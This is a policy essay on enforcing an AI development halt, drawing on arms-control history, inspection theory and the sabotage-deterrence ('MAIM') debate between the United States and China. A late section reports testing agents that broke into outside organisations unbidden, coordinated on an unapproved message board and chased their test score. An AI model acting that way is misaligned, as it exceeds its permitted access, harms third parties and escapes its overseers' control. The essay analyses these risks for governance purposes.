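Earlier detection might not have led to much of a penalty. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear ones. It had little wish to restart its programme and did not do so. Former Soviet scientists have said their superiors told them the American programme continued in secret. If Soviet leaders believed this, they thought the United States was already cheating, so being caught would not end any American restraint.

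### Missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites could not reliably find them. To address this, the United States proposed in the early 1980s that inspectors be allowed anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held stealth and radar technology.

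According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators solved this by having each side permanently watch only one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

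The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Some years later Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia flew it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it a shorter distance from a truck, so each test looked legal by itself. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and by 2017 it had deployed the missile.

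Washington protested, put two Russian companies under export controls and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Its threat to resume had been strong in 1987, when American missiles were already in Germany. By 2014 the United States had no comparable missiles ready and few allies eager to host them. It had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind. Russia gained a lead of several years in a weapon that added only modestly to the similar missiles it could already fire from ships and aircraft.

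### New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted them further. Both governments had to rely largely on their own intelligence.

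In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data. The United States stopped sending its own data but kept to the treaty's limits on weapons. This was mild reciprocity, because each side withheld data without starting an arms race. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes American government reports that found no large-scale Russian violation, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

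New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to respect the treaty's limits for another year. American officials wanted an agreement that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In November the leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

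### The danger of letting inspectors in

Most of these agreements relied on what each side could see from outside. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is so rare because inspections can reveal either too little or too much. In their model, inspections of a state that might secretly arm must be intrusive enough that it expects to be caught if it cheats. But they must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other.

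Suppose a government would comply only if cheating carried at least a 70 percent chance of detection, but inspections that raised the chance above 50 percent would show its rival where to aim. No level of access would then satisfy both sides. In the model, if this trade-off did not exist, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could admit more inspectors. Coe and Vaynman extend the model in an appendix to two states that can both arm, and they get similar results.

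Their clearest evidence comes from Iraq. The CIA placed people in UN inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have helped his enemies. Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had disarmed, and Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

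The trade-off could be severe for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors need more access when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and that this access reveals more when companies and armed forces share the technology. Both conditions apply to AI. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner trains models, what the army uses them for, and which cables or cooling pumps to sabotage. Weisiger observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that inspections are harder to combine with security when a country's forces are small. A country with only a few large data centres would have a similar problem.

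Coe and Vaynman suggest remedies such as better satellites or an impartial inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Iraq is a reason to doubt that states would trust the inspectorate. The INF sensor is more encouraging, and cryptographic checks on computation, if they worked, would serve much the same purpose for AI. Coe and Vaynman mention another option in a footnote. In the 1920s, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made mechanised armies easy to spot but meant giving up far too much. Halting the production of training chips applies the same idea to AI, and inference-only chips might reduce the loss.

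The theory probably explains less than claimed. Its cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, since some governments want to win. Politics can also change what governments will accept. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Mikhail Gorbachev would fit that argument, since he came to power in 1985 and the INF Treaty followed two years later.

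### Treaties that ask for little

States comply with most of their treaties, and the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement is only a small part of the reason. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, problems that governments can usually resolve by talking.

Downs and colleagues reply that compliance may be high because states choose treaties that are easy to comply with. The unratified SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, so complying with it would have shown little about their willingness to make sacrifices. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it.

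A deeper treaty usually needs a heavier penalty, because countries gain more by cheating on it. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Threatening two rounds of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent, because beyond that point the gain from cheating exceeds the loss from an endless trade war. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed. Downs and colleagues also find that world trade rules became easier to enforce as the rules became more demanding.

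The INF Treaty counts against this argument, because it abolished a whole class of missiles without formal penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues suggest that the arms treaties of that period seem to require large changes only when compared with a Soviet system that was disappearing. This is more convincing for the treaties of 1990 and 1991 than for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, although Soviet policy had already changed by then. The Chayeses' point about small violations also applies to an AI halt, because companies would miscount chips and misread definitions, and punishing honest mistakes would weaken assurance.

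A halt would be a very deep agreement, since both countries would give up progress in one of their most valuable industries. Their good record with shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply. Deep agreements normally create a temptation to cheat. But if both governments were worried enough about AI to prefer halting as long as the other did, which game theorists call a stag hunt, that temptation would be missing, and they might keep even a deep agreement with little enforcement.

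### When resuming the race is penalty enough

A violator benefits from its head start only until the other side catches up, so

length of the lead = time to detect + time to catch up − time before cheating pays

If a navy secretly starts a battleship that takes four years to build, and its rival notices after one year and takes just as long to build its own, the violator is one ship ahead for one year. After 1930 the British and American navies had 15 battleships each, so one more would hardly have decided a war. By contrast, the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 14 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before the defector Vladimir Pasechnik exposed it.

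New START worked even though a cheater could have gained extra warheads quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put up to 800 nuclear weapons on its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks, and that Russia could do something similar. Since each could match the other almost at once, neither had much to gain by going first. A few hundred extra warheads also would not have protected the cheater from retaliation.

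Reciprocity has therefore been enough to sustain arms control when cheating brought only a slow or small advantage and the other side could detect it and catch up. The potential violator also had to prefer mutual restraint to a renewed arms race. Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2002 did not, so the threat of ending their treaties could not keep them in.

### Reciprocity in an AI halt

In the earlier example of a secret training run the size of Astra's, a rival had confirmed the violation by day 86. If the rival immediately started the same run on an equal cluster, it would finish 86 days after the violator. An 86-day lead looks better than the year-long lead in the battleship case.

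Unlike a battleship, an AI model could help the violator design the next one. If the finished model made its owner's researchers ten times as fast, they could do more than two years' worth of ordinary research in those 86 days, and the gap would widen while the rival was still training its own model. If AI sped up research only slightly, or if the rival could steal the model, the lead would matter much less. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so a government could not be confident that it would have time to retaliate.

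The rival would also need chips and staff ready to resume. But anything that helps a state catch up with a violator also makes it easier for that state to violate the halt itself. The superpowers could tolerate large reserves of nuclear warheads on both sides because neither could win with them. In an AI halt, keeping 100,000 chips ready on each side would make the threat to resume more believable, but would also leave both countries five months from a forbidden model. If both sides dismantled their chips instead, an honest state would struggle to catch up with one that had hidden some.

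A government that fears superintelligence would also harm itself by resuming the race. Suppose, as before, that a project has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, causing a loss of 300, and that a rival's success would mean a loss of 100 for the government. A second project with the same independent risk would raise the chance of at least one escape to 36 percent, adding an expected loss of 48. If joining the race cut the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent, it would reduce the expected loss from a rival's success by only 25. The government would do better to stay out, and a confident violator could guess that it would. If the government also valued its own victory at 100 and had a 25 percent chance of it, the benefit of joining would rise to 50, roughly equal to the added loss.

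The battleship powers lost money when they resumed building, but they didn't have to worry about losing control of their own ships, as governments racing to build superintelligence might. The threat to race is therefore most believable from a government that thinks superintelligence is fairly safe, and such a government has the least reason to want a halt. The threat is also weaker from a country that is behind, because the leading country may expect to win the race.

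States could use smaller reciprocal penalties instead. After a minor violation, they could withhold data, as the United States did in 2023, or refuse to negotiate on something the violator wanted, as it did over Krasnoyarsk. Such penalties would suit a disputed chip count but work badly against a breakout, because expelling the other side's inspectors for a few months could hide an entire training run, and six years of diplomatic pressure would be far too slow. A government that could neither wait nor safely race would want a way to stop the project, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage.

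## Threats of sabotage between the United States and China

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States and China to damage each other's AI projects rather than let a rival reach superintelligence alone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For it to work, the two governments only have to recognise that each can wreck the other's projects.

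### Why a rival might attack

If a state's rival is close to superintelligence, the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the state's survival is at risk either way. They regard superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military research than as a weapon. It might let its owner track every enemy submarine and shoot down every enemy missile, and a country that could do both would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

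The owner's lead could grow quickly once AI systems did all the research on their successors, a process Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if AI research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a year would bring a decade of progress. They also think that anyone who started a recursion at full speed with current safeguards would probably lose control of it.

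Fear of a rising rival has led people to consider preventive attacks before. The United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons before 1964.

A frontier AI project would be hard to protect. It needs equipment worth billions of dollars, most of it in a few very large buildings that no current defence can shield from hypersonic missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, foreign agents could recruit the project's staff or break into its computers. A rival could also threaten something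 unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage against the developers.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows a project without revealing who is responsible.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

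Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay stable unless governments work to maintain it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Under their proposal, each government would explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that its rival did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. Governments would prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and would keep AI chips away from regimes and extremists who might not respond to threats.

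They also propose inspections, so that a government would not attack a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers. AI systems might do the inspecting, reading a site's code and reporting only whether the site complied. This could ease Coe and Vaynman's concern that human inspectors may learn too much, but both governments would have to trust the AI inspector.

### How the standoff differs from a halt

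A halt would forbid anyone from developing AI beyond a fixed limit. In the standoff, governments are alarmed largely by the gap between their own AI and their rival's. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticises MAIM as a forecast, and a reply posted below the essay defends the original paper. According to the reply, two states would have less reason to attack each other if they were confident that their AI capabilities would stay close. It even counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage, because the theft narrows the gap. Under a halt, the same theft would give a second government a forbidden model.

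The United States and China could therefore avoid attacking each other by advancing towards superintelligence at the same pace. Supporters of a halt would consider that a failure. However, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI does not depend on how far ahead the rival is, so a government that took this danger seriously might want both countries to stop.

The threat of sabotage could support a halt because neither power could veto the penalty for breaking it. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft are much the same attacks, carried out under agreed conditions. The halt would in turn add a written limit and inspectors, which an informal standoff lacks. In a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja hope that deterrence will delay superintelligence for some years while states arrange something more stable.

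### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, later broke the forecast into premises and gave each a probability. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and that China is deciding whether to attack, though he thinks the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

| Premise | What it means | Delaney's estimate |
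|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence | The Communist Party would lose power, or China would stop being a great power | About 70% |
| If so, China acts | Its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If China acts, the United States backs down | It gives way rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. The multiplication is still valid if each estimate already assumes that the earlier premises hold, as his wording suggests. If the last 60 percent is instead a general judgement of American resolve, the dependence raises the combined probability. For example, if China could read American intentions,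 it might attack 80 percent of the time when the United States would back down, but only 30 percent of the time when the United States would not. China would still attack 60 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all three premises hold would rise to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent.

The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But by his own definition, China's attacks would already have caused that delay before the United States decided how to respond, and the chance of reaching that point is 42 percent. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean a war between nuclear powers.

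Delaney also points out that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it foresaw this. Deterrence would then have worked without an attack. His estimates are one analyst's judgements. A halt would also need the threat to work for much longer than six months.

### Leaders who do not see the danger

China will not attack American projects out of fear of superintelligence unless its leaders believe that superintelligence is possible and close. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to it. Michael Mazarr, who led the RAND study of deterrence, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk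 of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services routinely spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They also expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is convincing about preparation, because an intelligence agency can plan an attack on a data centre without its government believing in superintelligence. But a president who orders the attack has to believe that the danger justifies the risk.

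Leaders may also doubt that a rival's lead would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that China had stayed only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. China could also protect its nuclear forces. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate. Defenders of MAIM answer that a short delay can become a large gap once AI automates AI research. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

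MIRI's David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI development, apart from export controls. Governments may think superintelligence is still far away, they may fear retaliation, or they may have carried out sabotage that outsiders haven't noticed. Still, the absence of open threats casts some doubt on the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

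### Vague limits

A government that sees the danger still has to decide when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the limit at the start of a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, but companies are automating research gradually, so the start may be hard to pinpoint. Abecassis argues that this would be the latest possible moment to respond, and that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. If it proved too fast to stop, they would use inspections to enforce earlier limits.

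They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact limit. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how devastating it would have to be. No one has brought down the American power grid that way. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO countries shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it were sure that none of them would shoot.

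These examples show that a vague threat can work when everyone can recognise a serious violation. A blackout across the United States would be unmistakable, whereas a rival might learn only months later that AI had taken over a laboratory's research. Vagueness also weakens assurance, because a Chinese company that wanted to avoid American sabotage would not know how large a model it could safely train and would have less reason to hold back.

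If statements don't make the limits clear, each country could learn them from the other's actions. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival would learn from early, mild attacks that it had gone too far, and Delaney adds that such attacks would leave time to negotiate. This works only if the rival notices the attack and understands what it means. Covert sabotage is meant to leave few signs, so it may look like an ordinary technical failure.

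### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can guarantee the failure of a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version, so they may lose only some of their progress in an attack. Even Stuxnet destroyed only about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he has yet to see an exercise in which sabotage stopped development. He concedes that the sample is small, and the result depends on what a game's designers assume about sabotage.

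Delays add up to a halt only if the attacker can repeat them quickly enough. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and an attack every six months destroys two months of progress. The project would still advance four months in every six and finish in about 18 months. To hold it back indefinitely, each attack would have to destroy all six months of progress. Meanwhile, the developers would be improving their defences and the attacker would be using up its secret access.

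Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raise another objection, which AI Frontiers quotes. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. A state that risks losing only the project may therefore decide to go ahead with it. In the earlier formula for when a violation is worthwhile, the punishment P is then zero, and even a regime with a 73 percent chance of stopping the project did not deter a violation. Threats against other targets would add a punishment but also increase the risk of war.

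Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but think sabotage would still be useful. A state under attack would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning and buried its data centres, its rivals would learn how determined it was and could consider stronger measures. Sabotage would thus reduce the advantage of racing, but it would fall well short of enforcing a halt, because supporters of a halt want no one to finish the race.

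AI projects may also be easier to protect from attack than the defenders of MAIM expect. Mazarr and his colleagues think that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest projects still depend on a few huge sites and fragile supply chains, and that moving the sites would slow a country down in the race. They are probably right for now, but during a long halt, a government that planned to violate it could spend years building protected sites.

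### Escalation between nuclear powers

Even an effective attack might be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but those strikes took place during a war and outside the United States, and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

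A comparison of expected losses shows why mild threats are easier to believe. Suppose a government regards domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 300. An attack is worthwhile on average if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected loss from the war it might cause. The chances in the table are illustrative.

| | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
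| Chance of stopping a dangerous project | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of causing a nuclear war | 2% | 20% |
| Expected cost of that war | 6 | 60 |
| Worthwhile if the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds | 20% | 75% |

With these numbers, a government would launch missiles only if it were fairly sure of the danger. If the chance of nuclear war were 30 percent, the expected loss from a strike would be 90, too high to justify it even if the danger were certain. The same government would use covert sabotage on quite weak suspicion. At the 20 percent threshold, four of every five projects it attacked would be harmless. The most believable threats are therefore the least likely to stop a project and the most likely to hit a harmless one.

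Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might still back down. Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a settlement in which both countries survive would satisfy most American goals. China might also agree to slow its own development in return. But an American president might not want to look weak, and Washington might assume that China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

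Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But those missiles showed up clearly in photographs, and the Soviet Union could remove them. An American government could not be as sure what was happening inside a Chinese data centre or whether China had deleted every copy of a model.

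### Striking first instead of striking back

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts this in a formula. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

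(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If D is 1,000, I is 10 and π is 90 percent, victory has to be worth more than about 122. If the enemy can hide most of its missiles and π falls to 10 percent, victory has to be worth more than 9,100. Secure weapons on both sides thus make waiting safe.

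In the model of an AI race, a country that controls the first highly capable AI dominates the other completely. If it loses control of the AI, both countries suffer. The country that is behind can't count on being able to retaliate later, so it has a reason to act early. This reasoning assumes that victory would be total. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the loser could still retaliate.

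Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is about acting first, and compare it with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison omits the main difficulty, which is that China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoia. They also think that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. This would give the leader a reason to finish quickly and its rival a reason to strike before it did.

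The defenders reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them. They have a point, because states would fear falling behind even if nobody talked about sabotage. But a government that officially threatens sabotage will order its military to prepare attacks, and the other side will see some of those preparations.

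RAND researchers have proposed relying on resilience instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons, and do not try to limit progress. These measures might well make war less likely. They would also make a halt harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more trouble monitoring dispersed and hardened data centres, and a violator would have less to fear from an attack.

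### Inspections that depend on threats

Abecassis argues that Hendrycks and colleagues reason circularly when they expect threats of sabotage to secure inspections. A government has to know that its rival has crossed a limit before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it may be unable to find out without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary published four months after his essay, makes a similar criticism and argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues allow.

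Spying offers a partial solution. A government could threaten a site it already knows about and demand access in return for leaving the site alone. The first inspections might reveal enough to justify further demands. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual process of this kind, in which vague threats become more precise as governments talk and learn more.

Threats of sabotage would not work against a project that nobody has found. Abecassis suggests that a government could threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, to force its rival to open everything to inspection. He considers this close to blackmail, sees no precedent for it, and thinks the inspection results would need very careful checking.

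Governments that already want a halt can avoid much of the circularity by agreeing on inspections first. They would then threaten sabotage against any country that broke the agreement, for instance by expelling its inspectors. An expulsion is easy to observe, and other governments would learn more from it than from a vague rumour about a new model. The threat therefore seems more useful for keeping inspectors in a country than for getting them in.

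### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI thought the test environment was isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them.

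In another case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations*). Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and had broken into OpenAI, American investigators might have traced the attack to a data centre in China and seen hundreds of programs working together against a leading AI developer. They would expect to see the same thing in a case of covert sabotage, the second step of the ladder. Beijing would have called the attack an accident whether or not it had ordered it. Wildeford and Delaney had warned in 2025 that AI systems could themselves become the attackers, and had asked whom a government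 would punish if those systems had no clear operator.

The best evidence of an accident would be in the company's own records. METR could infer the OpenAI agents' goals because it could study their messages and reasoning. An American agency would have that access to a Chinese company's records only if the company or the Chinese government granted it, and the agency might still suspect that someone had edited them. Even the company may not know at first that its agents were responsible. The Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

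A government could therefore probably tell such an accident from an attack, but only with the other side's cooperation and not in the first few days. That may be too slow in a crisis. If the United States treated the break-in as sabotage and responded one step higher on the escalation ladder, China would see the response as an unprovoked attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible. This is a good answer to the worry about anonymous saboteurs, but it does not deal with accidents, because a government that blames the wrong cause may retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. The ladder also depends on both sides understanding what each step means. As accidental break-ins become more common, either side can more easily dismiss a real warning as an accident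 or mistake an accident for a warning.

The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a rule for accidents. A country whose AI agents broke into foreign systems would have to report it within, say, two days of finding out, stop the agents, and let outside investigators read the relevant records. Refusing would not prove the attack was deliberate, but quick cooperation would be hard to fake if investigators could compare the records with the victim's. AI companies would have to detect accidents faster than OpenAI did in July.

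Such incidents may also change what governments want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of competition between superpowers, finds that a mutual moratorium can be in a state's own interest. It also points to signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, which makes a moratorium more likely to be in their interest. A government that has watched hundreds of agents organise an attack by themselves may take that danger more seriously, provided it believes the attack was an accident.

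### Moving the trigger back to chips

Abecassis would keep deterrence but have governments act much earlier, when a rival produced advanced chips, or gathered them into data centres, on the scale that frontier AI requires, rather than waiting for dangerous AI research. The table compares possible triggers and gives rough times for each. The second row uses the earlier example of a training run as large as Astra's on 100,000 H100s.

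| Trigger | Warning before a dangerous model might be ready | How visible it is from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Perhaps weeks or months | Hardly at all |
| The start of a very large training run | About five months | Poorly, without inspectors |
| Construction of a very large data centre | One or two years | Well, by satellite |
| Construction of an advanced chip plant | Several years | Well, and through equipment sales |

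An earlier trigger solves several of MAIM's problems. A government could see the violation without inspectors, which removes most of the circularity. It also would not mistake an accidental cyberattack for a chip plant. The greatest advantage is that governments would have years to respond, so they could try negotiation and sanctions before anyone considered sabotage. Sabotage would also do longer-lasting damage, since a developer can restart a training run in days but needs years to replace a chip plant.

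The main disadvantage of responding to early violations is that they look harmless. A government might risk war to stop a rival that was weeks from superintelligence, but few would do so over the construction of a chip plant. China could say that the plant would make chips for hospitals and cars, which might be true. Early violations are therefore an unsuitable trigger for large threats but a good one for small threats, such as cutting off equipment sales until the other side explains what it is building.

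Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits. Both countries would also have to give up something they now regard as vital. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would see a threat against its chip plants as a continuation of that policy unless American plants and data centres faced the same limits. A trigger based on chip production would also draw attention to Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI race already makes war there more likely.

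The United States and China already have data centres large enough to exceed any sensible threshold for sabotage. The first threat would therefore have to make the other side dismantle its data centres or open them to inspection, and compelling a nuclear power to do that would be far harder than deterring it from building something new. The two countries would first need an agreement on existing chips, with inspectors to check it. After that, a new chip plant or an undeclared data centre would be a clear violation, and the coalition could respond for years without bombing anything.

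## Reducing the reasons to defect

A regime can deter a government with a smaller threat if that government expects less from a forbidden project. In the earlier example of a weak regime, other states had only a 15 percent chance of stopping a project, and the government behind it saw no danger in the technology. Deterring that government would have taken a punishment of about 142, on a scale where success is worth 100. For the same regime, the table varies only the government's estimate of the chance that its developers lose control, an outcome again valued at -300.

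| Chance of losing control, in the government's view | Value of the project if nobody interferes | Punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 142 |
| 5% | 35 | 99 |
| 10% | 20 | 57 |
| 15% | 5 | 14 |
| 20% | −10 | None |

Persuading this government that the risk is 15 percent would cut the punishment needed to deter it to a tenth. Benefits for members, protection for those that comply and rules that keep rivals roughly level could reduce it further.

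### Convincing both governments

Governments have sometimes acted quickly on a new danger when each could check the evidence for itself. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, and American satellite data soon confirmed it. In September 1987, before scientists had fully settled the cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the suspected chemicals. But industry could replace those chemicals, and they gave nobody a military advantage.

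Warnings about AI come largely from American companies and researchers, so Beijing may see them as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Washington may suspect that Chinese appeals for restraint are meant to slow the United States. The most convincing evidence would probably be a failure that each government's scientists could reproduce in their own country's models. For example, if an American laboratory found a way to test whether a model hides its abilities, it could publish the test for Chinese laboratories to run on their own models. Giving them a dangerous model would be a more dramatic demonstration, but it would also help them build one.

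The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss something like this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suggests that talks could help both sides understand the risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, officials might never see the evidence that could change their minds.

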